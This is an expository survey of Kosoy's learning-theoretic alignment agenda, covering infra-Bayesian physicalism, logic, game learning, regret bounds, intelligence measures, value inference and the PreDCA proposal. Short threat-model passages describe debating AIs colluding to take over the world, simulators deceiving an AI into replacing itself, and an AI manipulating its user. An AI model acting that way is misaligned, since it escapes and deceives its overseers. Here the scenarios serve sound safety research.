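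The boundary also distorts which explanations the agent considers simple. The laws of physics describe particles and fields, but an agent with a camera has to predict pixels, so its hypotheses need *bridge rules* that translate between the two. These rules are far more complicated than the laws. Kosoy gave an example in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a 2022 AXRP interview. Somebody throws a towel over the camera, and every pixel goes black. The agent might now suppose that ordinary physics holds only until all the pixels are black, and that a constant of nature then changes. A physicist would dismiss this idea because no law of physics singles out one camera. But for the agent, "all pixels are black" is a very short description, so the strange hypothesis is only slightly more complicated than the true one.

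*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, November 2021) proposed an agent that describes the universe from outside and then looks for itself in it. The agent knows its own source code. For each hypothesis about the universe, it works out where that code runs and what inputs the code receives there, and it expects to observe those inputs. If the code doesn't run anywhere under a hypothesis, the agent can more or less ignore that hypothesis.

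This requires a precise meaning for "the universe runs this program", which Definition 1.1 of the article supplies. An *assignment* gives every program an output. The agent has to consider many assignments, including impossible ones, because it has not yet worked out what every program does. Let Γ be the set of all assignments and Φ the set of physical states. A hypothesis Θ is a convex set of measures on pairs (y, x), with y in Γ and x in Φ. Each measure may have a total mass below 1, and if Θ contains a measure, it also contains every smaller one.

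The definition adds a third component α, the set of assignments that the running programs leave open. If the universe runs nothing, α is all of Γ. Each program that runs shrinks α to the assignments that give that program its actual output. The *bridge transform* of Θ contains every measure on triples (y, α, x) that meets two conditions:

1. The assignment y always belongs to α.
2. For any function s from assignments to assignments, replace each y with s(y), discard the triples in which s(y) is not in α, and then ignore α. The measure on pairs that remains must belong to Θ.

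Condition 2 tests what would happen if programs had different outputs. If the universe does not run a program, the same physical state should be possible whatever the program's output is.

In a simple example, a single program outputs 0 or 1, and the physical world is a screen showing 0 or 1. The two possible assignments are therefore 0 and 1. The agent does not know the program's output but believes that the screen displays it, so the possible pairs of output and screen are (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the output is 0 and α contains both assignments, changing the output to 1 gives the pair (1, 0), which the hypothesis forbids. So α can contain only the actual output, which means that the universe runs the program.

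Now suppose the agent believes the screen always shows 0. The possible pairs are (0, 0) and (1, 0), so changing the output causes no contradiction. α may contain both assignments, and the universe need not run the program.

The definition depends on Knightian uncertainty. If the agent were already certain that the output is 0, any change to the output would contradict the hypothesis, and the program would count as running in every possible universe. With ordinary probability distributions, nearly all programs would count as running all the time.

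#### The monotonicity objection

The definition has the awkward consequence that the agent can become sure that a program is running but never that it is not. A smaller α means that more programs are running, and any triple in the bridge transform still passes if α shrinks, as long as α still contains y. This is because condition 2 then discards more triples, so the measure that remains is smaller, and Θ contains every smaller measure.

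This, combined with planning for the worst case, limits what the agent can want. Suppose it assigns a loss of 1 if the universe runs a simulation of a person in torment, and 0 otherwise. The agent can never rule the simulation out, so its worst-case loss is 1 whatever it does, and it has no reason to prevent the simulation. It can still try to bring about a simulation it likes. Kosoy and Appel call this limit the *monotonicity principle*, under which running an additional program can never make things worse by the agent's own standards.

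Most people would rather have no simulated person than one in torment, and the monotonicity principle conflicts with that preference. In a 2023 post, Matolcsi argued that the principle follows naturally from infra-Bayesianism and saw this as a problem for the theory. When Kosoy reviewed *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* a year after its publication, she called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to it. She said that every solution she knew of required accepting a strange philosophical conclusion, but the theory was still her best guess about naturalized induction.

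The monotonicity principle also undermines some proposals for making AI safe, such as AI debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Debate relies on one AI's gain being the other's loss, but under the principle, running another program harms neither AI, so their interests cannot be strictly opposed. Kosoy concluded that two such AIs would take over the world together and then run each debater's code with the input "I won the debate".

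Kosoy later revised the framework to remove the principle. In the revised version, a program does not run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. If the screen always shows 0, the agent now concludes that the program is not running, so it can prefer that outcome. This answers the objection about preferences but gives the agent no new evidence. She still thinks that an agent cannot confidently learn from experience that a program is not running. The agent's confidence that the program is not running comes from how it builds its hypotheses.

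#### Open directions and quantum mechanics

ALTER accepted work on any research direction listed in the 2021 article. Kosoy reported little progress on the theory's open problems in the year after publication, because she had spent most of that time on regret bounds. One technical gap was that a realistic theory needs infinitely many programs, but the definition does not extend to them in the obvious way. At a workshop in January 2023, Kosoy wrote up a construction that lets each output depend on only finitely many others. She also lacked a settled definition of what it means for a physicalist agent to learn.

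The theory's one substantial application to physics is *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which a researcher who posts as Yegreg published in early 2024. Quantum theory gives probabilities for measurements of a particle's position and for measurements of its momentum, but no joint probability for the two. This suits a theory built on credal sets, which can contain every joint distribution that agrees with the separate ones. The bridge transform then determines which programs such a universe runs, including any that are observers.

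### Infra-Bayesian logic

In ordinary logic, a statement corresponds to the set of cases in which it is true. "The ball is red or black" corresponds to the set {red, black}. Kosoy proposed a logic in which statements correspond to infradistributions, so that one language can express facts, probabilities and complete ignorance. For example, "red has probability 1/3" corresponds to the credal set of all distributions that give red that probability. Joining two statements with "and" gives the set of distributions that belong to both sets, and joining them with "or" gives the smallest convex set that contains both.

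Such a language would let an agent express hypotheses about its environment as formulas. The agent could give shorter formulas more weight, as AIXI does with shorter programs, and each formula could leave part of the environment unspecified. The prize therefore covered both the logic and its applications to reinforcement learning. A good answer would define the meaning of every formula and show that agents can reason and learn efficiently with some useful class of them.

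Kosoy wanted a *higher-order* logic, in which statements can also be about other statements. In her design, every operation must be continuous, meaning that a small change in the input statements may cause only a small change in the result. She later found that "and" breaks this rule when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, and so does "for all".

The problem shows up with a number between 0 and 1. The statements "the number is exactly 0.5" and "the number is exactly 0.5 + 1/n" contradict each other for every n, however large. But as n grows, the second statement approaches the first, and combining the first with itself gives no contradiction, so the result of combining the two statements jumps at the limit. This cannot happen with finitely many outcomes, because no outcome can approach another without eventually being equal to it.

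In mid-2023, while the contest was open, a researcher who posts as harfe published *Infra-Bayesian Logic*, which reported an unsuccessful search for a workable semantics, a rule that gives every formula a meaning. A *first-order* version is fully defined and allows statements about objects but not about other statements. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy considers this version less natural for describing an agent's environment.

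#### A conjecture about efficient reasoning

The simplest version of the logic has only basic statements joined by "and" and "or", with rules about which statements imply which. Checking whether a set of such rules is consistent may be much easier than in ordinary logic, where the problem is NP-hard. Kosoy conjectures that the check takes polynomial time if the credal sets come from equations, such as "red has probability 1/3", rather than inequalities, such as "red has probability at least 1/3".

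Her evidence comes from a related logic in which statements correspond to flat spaces through the origin, such as lines and planes. "And" gives the intersection of two spaces, and "or" gives the smallest space that contains both. Suppose that any two of the statements a, b and c contradict each other, but that at least one of any two is true. In ordinary logic this is impossible. If a is true, b and c are both false, but one of them has to be true. If a is false, b and c are both true, but they contradict each other. Three different lines through the origin of a plane satisfy both conditions, because any two meet only at the origin and together span the plane.

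To test such rules, Kosoy gives each statement a number between 0 and 1 for the dimension of its space divided by the dimension of the whole space. If a implies b, a's number must not exceed b's. For any two statements a and b, the numbers for "a and b" and "a or b" must have the same sum as the numbers for a and b. In the example, each pair must add up to 1, so all three numbers are 1/2, which is correct for lines in a plane. Finding such numbers is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve in polynomial time.

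Any consistent set of rules gives a solution, because one can read the numbers off the spaces. Kosoy conjectures the converse and has an argument for it, but not a full proof. A contestant could have worked on this problem without solving the difficulties of the higher-order logic. A complete proof would still have needed a further step to carry the result from flat spaces back to infradistributions.

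### Population games and the grain of truth

The next topic is agents that learn while playing against one another. ALTER asked in particular how far infra-Bayesianism helps with the grain-of-truth problem. A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give some weight to the opponent's actual strategy.

Matching pennies shows why this is hard to achieve. Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. Alice wins a coin if the sides match, and Bob wins it if they differ. Suppose that both follow deterministic strategies, and that each has the other's strategy among the hypotheses. After enough rounds, each can predict the other and so wins nearly every time. This is impossible because only one player can win each round, so at least one of them must have left out the other's real strategy. They could avoid the contradiction by tossing fair coins. But a Bayesian player who expects her opponent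 to toss a coin does equally well by choosing heads, choosing tails or tossing a coin herself, so she has no reason to toss it.

Game theorists have proved general results about this problem. *Fixed points in mortal population games* reviews a theorem by Foster and Young that in almost all repeated two-player games with uncertain payoffs, rational players fail to learn each other's strategies and do not settle on a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Nachbar's *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003) shows that in a large class of repeated games, no beliefs satisfy three natural conditions at once. Roughly, if players consider a sufficiently rich set of strategies, their best responses fall outside that set.

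There are partial ways around these results. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) requires only that players be able to learn optimal play by the opponent, not every possible strategy. This makes rational learning of an equilibrium possible in some games, including coordination games. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein gave the players a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. Kosoy objects that many oracles are possible and all the players have to use the same one, so somebody would have to coordinate the players' design in advance.

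An infra-Bayesian agent does not need a complete model of its opponent. In matching pennies, it can make no assumptions about the opponent's moves. If it always shows heads, it might lose every round, but if it tosses a fair coin, it wins half the rounds on average against any opponent. Because it plans for the worst case, it has a reason to toss the coin, whereas the Bayesian player had none. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, two infra-Bayesian agents that can randomise necessarily converge to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games, as long as the game is among their hypotheses.

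In other games, planning for the worst case can be too pessimistic. In a stag hunt, a player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the partner does. Two players who both hunt stag get 4 each, but a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. An agent that assumes nothing about its partner's choice therefore always hunts hare. It does better if it can learn a partial fact, such as that at least 90% of partners hunt stag, because hunting stag then earns an average of at least 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The open question is whether agents that learn such facts about one another will settle on a sensible outcome.

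Kosoy suggests studying this in *population games*, where players from large populations meet in random groups and almost never meet the same opponent twice. A player then has little reason to build a reputation or punish anyone. Suppose a fraction q of a population hunts stag. Hunting stag is worth 4q on average and hunting hare is worth 3, so stag is better if q is above 3/4. The population can stay as it is if everyone hunts stag, if nobody does, or if exactly three-quarters do. But the mixed state is unstable, because if a few players switch, others gain by switching the same way.

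A fixed point is a state in which the population as a whole no longer changes. Kosoy says that at least one fixed point always exists, and that under very mild assumptions about how the players learn, every fixed point corresponds to an approximate Nash equilibrium, with the approximation becoming exact as players grow more patient. A strong entry would have shown which fixed points attract a population that starts nearby, since a real population will probably never be at an unstable one.

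#### Regret bounds published after the contest

A theorem about agents that learn in games needs to include their rate of learning. Two later papers, one by Kosoy and one by Appel and Kosoy, extended the infra-Bayesian regret bounds beyond toy settings.

Kosoy announced *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* on 10 May 2024 under the title *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits*. The paper extends the gambling machine problem by giving each lever a credal set of possible outcome distributions, from which an adversary chooses one in each round. The agent knows which hypotheses about the levers are possible but not which one is true. For hypotheses with a suitable linear structure, Kosoy gives an algorithm whose regret over N rounds grows roughly in proportion to √N, so the average regret per round shrinks toward zero.

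Two simplified models by Kosoy show how much the linear structure matters. In one, each hypothesis is a point in a finite-dimensional space, and a linear equation determines which outcomes it allows. The agent always adopts the surviving hypothesis with the highest predicted reward and pulls the lever that is best under that hypothesis. It makes a mistake only if the reward is lower than predicted, in which case the outcome refutes the hypothesis and removes at least one dimension from the space of survivors. In ten dimensions, the agent therefore makes at most ten mistakes.

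In the other model, hypotheses are inequalities. Levers and hypotheses are both points on a d-dimensional sphere, and each hypothesis sets only a minimum reward for each lever. This minimum is highest for the lever at the same point as the hypothesis. For some small ε, an adversary can give a reward of 1 − ε for every lever that is not very close to the true hypothesis. Each pull then rules out only a small patch of the sphere with radius √(2ε), so the learner needs at least on the order of (2ε)^(−d/2) pulls. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, this is more than 300 million. Partial knowledge can therefore be hard to learn even when it has a simple mathematical form.

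Appel and Kosoy extended the theory in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, which they announced in April 2025 as infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory. In their setting, each decision has a convex set of outcome distributions, and the adversary can choose from it based on everything that has happened so far. Their upper and lower bounds do not match exactly, but they are close enough to determine which sets of hypotheses are learnable with regret that grows no faster than N raised to some power below 1, such as N^0.9. Appel and Kosoy also improved the known bounds for linear bandits and for reinforcement learning with a small number of states, though they did not look for computationally efficient algorithms.

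A researcher can use these bounds to prove how well one agent does against an adversary. Population games also require a theory of what happens when every player is learning, because each player's environment changes as the others learn.

### Superrationality and thermodynamic equilibria

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. For example, they might get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that players who know that they reason identically should expect to make the same choice, and should therefore cooperate, because 3 is better than 1. He called this *superrationality*.

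Hofstadter's argument works only when the players are in the same position. In *Superrationality in arbitrary games* (2015), Kosoy proposed a new kind of equilibrium that would extend it to any game. She considered transparent agents, which can read each other's code. Two such agents that always defect are still in a Nash equilibrium, but Kosoy thought it was unstable because other agents do just as well against a defector and better against agents willing to cooperate. A small amount of randomness in the choice of agent would therefore upset the equilibrium.

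She introduced this randomness with a formula from thermodynamics. In a *thermodynamic equilibrium*, players do not always choose the best strategy. If U(s) is the expected payoff of strategy s against the opponents, a player chooses s with probability proportional to

exp(U(s)/T),

where T is a number called the temperature. At a high temperature, players choose almost at random. At a temperature close to zero, they nearly always choose one of the best strategies. Each player's probabilities must be correct given the probabilities of the others. Economists call this a *logit equilibrium*, and Kosoy uses their name in her 2023 account.

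The effect appears when the prisoner's dilemma repeats many times. The tit-for-tat strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. If the players are patient, there is a Nash equilibrium in which both play tit-for-tat and another in which both always defect.

Suppose that the discount factor is 0.999, the temperature is 0.01, and the only two strategies are tit-for-tat and always defecting. Payoffs are scaled so that a player who gets 3 in every round has a total of 3. Against an opponent who always defects, defecting earns 1. Tit-for-tat earns 0.999, because it loses only in the first round. This difference is small relative to the temperature, so a player chooses tit-for-tat about 47.5% of the time.

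If the opponent uses the same mixture, tit-for-tat earns about 1.95 on average and defecting earns about 1.00. The difference is now almost 95 times the temperature, so players almost never defect. Universal defection is therefore not a logit equilibrium, although it is a Nash equilibrium. The argument works only if players are so patient that the loss from cooperating once is small compared with the temperature. The temperature must also be small compared with the benefits of lasting cooperation.

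In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy conjectures that this holds much more generally, for any repeated game in which the strategies are finite-state machines (simple programs with limited memory) with enough states. As players become patient and the temperature falls in the way just described, every logit equilibrium would approach *Pareto efficiency*, meaning that no other outcome would benefit one player without harming another. She leaves open whether the machines need a common limit on their size and whether the conjecture extends to games whose rules change from round to round.

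If it is true, players could reach the cooperative outcomes of superrationality without having to reason that they are alike. A proof would have to deal with the fact that logit equilibria depend on how one counts strategies, a known weakness. Two machines that differ only in situations that never arise count as two strategies, so together they get twice the probability of one. Larger machines allow a huge number of such near-duplicates, which could favour either cooperation or defection.

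#### Infra-Bayesian haggling

Kosoy later developed an approach that starts from a learning algorithm instead of an equilibrium. A scholar in the MATS research training programme wrote it up as *Infra-Bayesian haggling*. As in the bandit model with linear equations, the agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis that its experience has not yet refuted.

For example, suppose two agents repeatedly divide ten coins. Each demands a share, and both get nothing if the demands total more than ten. Each begins with the hypothesis that the other will settle for one coin, so both demand nine and get nothing. This refutes both hypotheses, and each agent moves to its next most favourable one. Once both demand five, they get what they expected and have no reason to change. But if they lower their demands in larger steps, they may stop at four each and leave two coins unclaimed.

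According to *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, this behaviour typically gives a Pareto-efficient outcome in two-player games, though not always. Nash equilibrium narrows down the outcome much less, because repeated games have so many Nash equilibria, both efficient and inefficient. With three or more players, the agents may end up in a stable cycle of outcomes. The write-up presents the idea as a direction for further research, and its argument for efficiency is partly informal.

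Kosoy also considers exact copies of an agent in different roles. Each copy knows that the others follow the same policy, so choosing a policy means choosing for all of them. The best policy maximises a weighted average of the payoffs in each role. The weights are the agent's prior probabilities of being in each role, and since it cannot learn them from experience, they amount to a notion of fairness. Kosoy hopes to extend this to agents that are only similar, but it is unclear how similar they would need to be.

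### Infra-Bayesian Turing reinforcement learning

An agent can have all the information it needs and still not know what to do. For example, a delivery robot may have a perfect map of a city but not have worked out the shortest route. Philosophers call this *logical uncertainty*. Infra-Bayesian Turing reinforcement learning is Kosoy's model of an agent that has to deal with it.

The agent has its own computer as well as its usual actions and observations. It can run any program, observe the output and learn from it. Its beliefs about programs can affect its beliefs about the world, as when a robot simulates several routes before driving off. Kosoy told Filan that this model was the starting point for physicalism. In 2023 she renamed such agents *metacognitive*, because "reinforcement learning" in the old name suggested environments without traps.

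An agent that can experiment on a computer can describe a very complicated world with a simple hypothesis. "The world behaves like the output of this program" is a short statement even if the program would take centuries to run. The agent may therefore have a true hypothesis about the world without knowing what certain programs do. No computable hypothesis can describe the output of every program, so the agent's knowledge about programs will always be incomplete, which is why Kosoy represents it with infra-Bayesian beliefs.

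Experiments on the computer are also safer than experiments in the world, because most programs do no lasting harm. An agent can repeatedly simulate jumping off a cliff, whereas a real jump could destroy it. It can learn about programs by trial and error and then use the results to plan in a world that contains traps.

#### What a theorem would have to show

The first difficulty is defining regret for such an agent. If the standard is what an agent could achieve without running any programs, the robot can meet it with a poor route. If the agent is instead compared with one that already knows the output of every program, the robot has to find the shortest route immediately, which is usually infeasible. Kosoy wants a standard between the two that compares the agent with the best it could do by running programs and learning from them.

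*Logical induction*, an earlier theory by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy considers this theory insufficient because it guarantees good beliefs but not success in achieving goals, and gives no useful limit on how long learning takes. A logical inductor also learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, while a metacognitive agent should choose which programs to run and use what it learns to improve its own learning.

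She suggested starting from a classical result about learning finite automata, which are machines with a limited number of internal states. A learner can identify an unknown automaton efficiently if it can run the automaton on any input, and can also propose a description of it and receive a counterexample if the description is wrong. The number of questions it needs grows only polynomially with the number of states. A metacognitive agent can run programs directly, and it can obtain counterexamples by predicting outputs from its current description until a prediction fails.

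Real programs would often need automata with an enormous number of states, even when they have short descriptions. Kosoy therefore wants the number of questions to depend on the length of the description instead. In March 2023, during the contest, Kosoy published *Compositional language for hypotheses about computations*, which develops a language for such descriptions. How efficiently an agent could learn them remained an open problem.

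She has since sketched a fuller definition of learning for physicalist agents. It divides the agent into a simulator that runs programs, a learner that decides which programs to run, and a controller that acts in the world. The learner has to choose its tests at random because an infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case. If it always tested the same cases, it would have to assume that programs behave as expected only in those cases.

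The definition leaves out the side effects of running programs, because an agent that worried about them could not experiment freely. This is risky because a sufficiently detailed simulation could contain a hostile agent that influences the outside world. Kosoy thinks this is unlikely as long as the agent being trained receives no observations from the world during training. A proof under her definition would show that the agent learns, but the safety of its experiments would need a separate argument.

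#### Ambiguous online learning

Some of the mathematics for this topic may come from the simpler setting of *online learning*. An agent that predicts the outputs of programs one after another is doing online learning, and its hypotheses may leave some outputs open. Kosoy studies this kind of prediction in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, which she announced in June 2025. The learner may give several possible answers, and its prediction is correct if the right answer is among them and the true hypothesis allows all the others.

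For example, suppose the true rule for a certain day allows rain or snow but not sunshine, and it rains. "Rain or snow" is a correct prediction, but "rain, snow or sunshine" is a mistake, even though it rained, because the rule excludes sunshine. Without this condition, a learner could succeed by listing every possible answer each time.

Kosoy proved that sets of hypotheses fall into three classes, according to how many mistakes the best possible learner makes over N rounds. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number is either constant, proportional to √N, or proportional to N. In the last case, the learner keeps making mistakes at a steady rate. The theorem covers only prediction, but a metacognitive agent also has to decide which programs to run and how to act on what it learns.

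## The eligible questions on intelligence, values and irreversible mistakes

The other three topics on ALTER's list were a definition of intelligence, models of value learning based on that definition, and reinforcement learning with traps. Value learning means using people's behavior to infer what they want, so that an AI can help them get it.

### Measuring intelligence

Kosoy measures an agent's intelligence by how hard it is to match by luck. Suppose a random program takes over the agent's controls. The less likely it is to do at least as well as the agent, the more intelligent the agent is. The formula is

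g(G|U) = −log₂ Pr[U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G*)], where π is a random policy drawn from ξ.

- G is the agent, described as a program, and G* is the policy it actually follows.
- ⌈G⌉ is the agent's boundary, meaning the inputs and outputs that connect it to the rest of the world.
- U is a utility function. U(⌈G⌉, π) measures how well things turn out if policy π controls those outputs.
- ξ is a probability distribution over policies that gives more weight to those a short program can produce.

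An agent scores 10 bits if a random program has a 1/1024 (2^-10) probability of doing at least as well, and each further bit halves that probability. The score depends on the goal U. A strong chess program scores high if U rewards winning, but close to zero if U rewards losing, since almost any program loses at least as often.

An older measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter takes an agent's average reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI has the highest possible score. But simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe the environments, and with some languages AIXI behaves absurdly, for example by repeating one action forever because it expects any other to lead to a permanent hell. Legg and Hutter also treat the reward as something the agent observes, which excludes agents that care about things they never see.

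In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy developed her definition into a measure that needs no goal to be specified in advance. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x. The score of a policy π is

g(π) = max over U and ζ of [min K(π′) − K(U, ζ)],

where ζ is a simplicity prior like AIXI's and the minimum covers every policy π′ that does at least as well as π. If no program shorter than 1,000 bits can match a policy's performance, and 200 bits are enough to describe the goal and the prior, the policy scores at least 800. A computable policy can't score much above the length of its own shortest program, because that program matches it. AIXI's score is infinite. Changing the programming language changes any score by at most a fixed constant.

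A policy can score highly because no program can search through all policies and pick exactly the best one. If a short program could do this, every policy would score low. The search is impossible because a prior over all computable environments is uncomputable. Among programs of up to 1,000 bits, the best still falls short of AIXI, and some longer program does better. For real agents, Kosoy also considered a version that counts computing time and memory. A short program can examine every possible game of chess, for example, but it would take far too long to choose a move.

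The prize covered the mathematical properties of the definition. Kosoy's 2023 article suggested several questions:

- **Equivalence:** Do the versions based on probability and on program length always agree up to a constant?
- **Chance:** Kosoy conjectures that a random process is very unlikely to produce an intelligent policy. Randomness easily produces complexity, since 1,000 coin tosses almost always take nearly 1,000 bits to describe. But she expects most complex policies to be useless for any simple goal.
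- **Gaps:** How close together are the scores that policies can have?
- **Small machines:** With fixed sets of inputs and outputs, it takes roughly n log n bits to describe a machine with n internal states, which limits its score. Do any machines come close to the limit?

In a later review of her article, Kosoy listed progress on many parts of the agenda but none on these questions.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

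To infer an agent's goal, Kosoy looks for a utility function that is simple and makes the agent look intelligent. She gives U a probability proportional to

2^(g(G|U) − K(U)).

One more bit of intelligence doubles the probability, and one more bit of complexity halves it.

Soto (2022), in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled*, gives an example in which Alice takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket. She may have wanted exactly these items in this order, or just red things. Suppose there are 16 kinds of item, four of them red, and a random policy picks each kind with equal probability every time. The policy matches Alice's exact sequence with probability 1/65,536, which gives 16 bits of intelligence, but specifying the sequence also takes 16 bits, so the difference is 0. The policy picks four red items with probability 1/256, which gives 8 bits. If "red things"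 takes 3 bits to describe, the difference is 5, so this goal is 2^5 = 32 times as probable as the exact sequence.

The method works only if ξ gives shorter programs higher probability. Suppose an agent has made a million yes-or-no choices, all of which a 1,000-bit program can reproduce. If each choice under ξ were a coin toss, the goal "make exactly these choices" would gain a million bits for intelligence and lose only about 1,000 for complexity. If shorter programs are more probable, a program drawn from ξ makes the same choices with probability around 2^(−1000), so the goal gains only about 1,000 bits, which the loss for complexity roughly cancels.

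Armstrong and Mindermann argued that nobody can infer a goal from behaviour alone, because every policy is optimal for a goal that rewards exactly that policy. Kosoy's complexity penalty rules out this goal, but several simple goals might still fit the same behaviour. She conjectured that these goals could not differ much in an ideal case, where one policy is optimal in AIXI's sense for two computable utility functions. Roughly speaking, one function would be a rescaled version of the other near any possible history. She later noted that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true. Value learning therefore lacks a uniqueness theorem even for a perfect agent, let alone for humans.

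Behaviour also depends on beliefs. Someone who leaves an umbrella at home may think rain unlikely or may not mind getting wet. A 10% chance of losing 10 and a 50% chance of losing 2 both give an expected loss of 1, so they lead to the same choice. Because probability and utility can often both change without changing any decision, Kosoy suggests inferring their product.

### Physicalist superimitation

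An AI that imitates a person also imitates her mistakes. Kosoy calls the alternative *superimitation*, in which an AI takes a person's policy and pursues the same goals much more effectively. One difficulty is that it seems possible to infer goals exactly only from a perfectly intelligent agent, whom nobody can improve on. With a real person, errors in the inferred goal could cancel out the benefit of better planning. The AI therefore needs some advantage over the person, such as a faster computer.

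The AI also has to know what the goal refers to. If the utility function depends only on what a person observes, the AI could satisfy it by showing her pleasant illusions. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a utility function can instead depend on which computations the universe runs.

*Physicalist superimitation* combines these ideas in a proposal for a safe AI. Kosoy called it PreDCA in 2022, short for "precursor detection, classification and assistance", and has since renamed it computational superimitation. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would:

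1. Find all the agents, by working out which programs the universe runs and how intelligent each one is.
2. Identify the user among them, and discard the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one.
3. Infer the user's utility function from her policy.

The AI would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility across all remaining hypotheses, using the utility function of the user in each one. In the 2022 version, the candidates were "precursors", agents that could have prevented the AI from existing. Soto points out that these might include a cat that could have chewed through the power cable. Kosoy proposed identifying the user by how quickly the user and the AI affect each other. For example, the user could read the AI's output on a screen while the AI watched the user through a camera. The AI would consider only the goals the user had before it began to influence her,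 so it would gain nothing by manipulating her.

#### Do humans have utility functions?

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy answers the common objection that humans are too inconsistent to have a utility function. She argues that the sun has no exact centre of mass either, because nobody can say precisely which particles belong to it, but the concept is still useful in astronomy. Calling an AI "aligned" also assumes that people have values for it to be aligned with. She adds that people often change their behaviour when they learn that it is irrational, which suggests that it was a mistake rather than the pursuit of a strange goal.

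This is a reasonable defence of the concept, but the AI still has to tell mistakes from values. Soto expects the complexity penalty to help, assuming a utility function with a person's biases is more complex than one without them. Impatience is a likely exception, since a strong preference for immediate rewards takes very few bits to describe.

Soto also lists a requirement that an AI serving the goals of people alive today leave room for later moral progress. If the user wants future generations to decide for themselves, a correctly inferred utility function will include that wish. The AI would have no reason to leave room for changes that the user does not want.

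#### Simulated worlds

Another objection, which Kosoy described in her 2022 interview with Filan, is that an outside agent could deceive the AI about which universe it is in. An AI that describes the world from its own viewpoint needs complicated rules to connect physics with its camera's input. Agents in a universe with simpler physics could simulate the AI and store its inputs where a short rule can locate them. If this makes the simulation hypothesis 100 bits shorter than the ordinary one, the AI assigns it 2^100 times the probability.

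The simulators could then control the AI's predictions. A false prediction would eventually expose them, but that might be too late, because by then they could have convinced the AI that something terrible would happen unless it replaced itself with a program of their choice.

Physicalism removes the penalty for camera rules. Kosoy also conjectures that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. To deceive an AI that is watching its user, the simulators have to simulate the user too. If the user reasons as a physicalist, she should find the simulation about as likely as the AI does, so the AI would not act on a belief that she would reject.

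The conjecture is still informal, and it is unclear whether humans reason as physicalist agents. The simulators might also need only a crude copy of the user, one she would not recognise as herself. Kosoy suggests that the AI could count such copies as possible users.

In 2023 she described the whole proposal as informal and prioritized the underlying theory of agents, which she expects to also help with other safety proposals. Contestants could work on superimitation without physicalism, and she recommended starting that way.

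### Reinforcement learning with traps

A simulated world is dangerous because the AI might do something irreversible before it discovers the deception. Traps are a problem even when nobody is trying to deceive the AI.

In the earlier example with two possible worlds, action A gives a reward of 1 per step forever in one world and 0 in the other, and action B does the reverse. This version adds a safe action C, which gives 0.5 per step in both. The agent cannot determine which world it is in from anything it observes before choosing A or B.

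Adding C does not make a regret bound possible. Whatever the agent does, its expected rewards in the two worlds still add up to 1 per step, so its regret is at least 0.5 per step in at least one of them. An agent that always chooses C has a regret of exactly 0.5 per step in both worlds.

A Bayesian agent can still choose, but only by relying on its prior. If it assigns probability 0.6 to the world where A gives a reward, the expected reward is 0.6 for A and 0.5 for C. It chooses A and accepts a 40% chance of never getting any reward. In a world without traps, experience would gradually correct a bad prior, but here the evidence comes too late. Designers therefore have to choose the prior much more carefully.

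Traps are especially common when agents deal with one another. Other agents remember what has happened, so a betrayal may be impossible to undo.

#### Why the best plan is hard to find

A *Bayes-optimal* policy has the highest expected reward under the agent's prior. When there are traps, even approximating such a policy is NP-hard, according to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. This is true even if there are only a few hypotheses, each small and without randomness.

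In one example, an agent can set each of two switches, x and y, to true or false, but only once. A door to a permanent reward opens if the settings meet a condition that depends on which of three equally likely worlds the agent is in: "x or y", "not x or y" or "not y". If the door is closed after the last switch is set, it stays closed forever. No setting satisfies all three conditions, but some satisfy two, so the best policy succeeds with probability 2/3.

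Each world is easy to handle alone. But with many switches and conditions, finding the best setting is the maximum satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard. If the agent could reset the switches, it could satisfy one condition after another until the door opened.

ALTER suggested studying *finite-state policies*, which have a fixed number of memory states. With two actions, two possible observations and three memory states, there are 2^3 × 3^6 = 5,832 policies, so a computer can compare them all. With ten memory states, there are about 10^23. In the switch example, an agent may need a separate memory state for each switch, so the original problem returns as the memory grows. A useful theorem would have to identify policies that are simple enough to search efficiently but can still behave well.

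Kosoy also proposed looking for the best possible approximation. If every condition in the switch problem involves exactly three different switches, random settings satisfy 7/8 of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless P = NP, even when some setting satisfies every condition. Kosoy hopes researchers can find similarly exact limits for Bayesian planning. She considers this much less likely if the planning problem is PSPACE-hard, which would probably make it harder than the NP-hardness result shows.

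#### Starting from a safe baseline

ALTER's other suggestion was to give the agent a policy that its designers already know to be safe. In Kosoy's version, the agent starts with a set of actions known to be safe. It may discover that other actions are safe by exploring these, and then find still more by exploring those. She wants to compare the agent with the best policy that uses only actions it can discover to be safe in this way.

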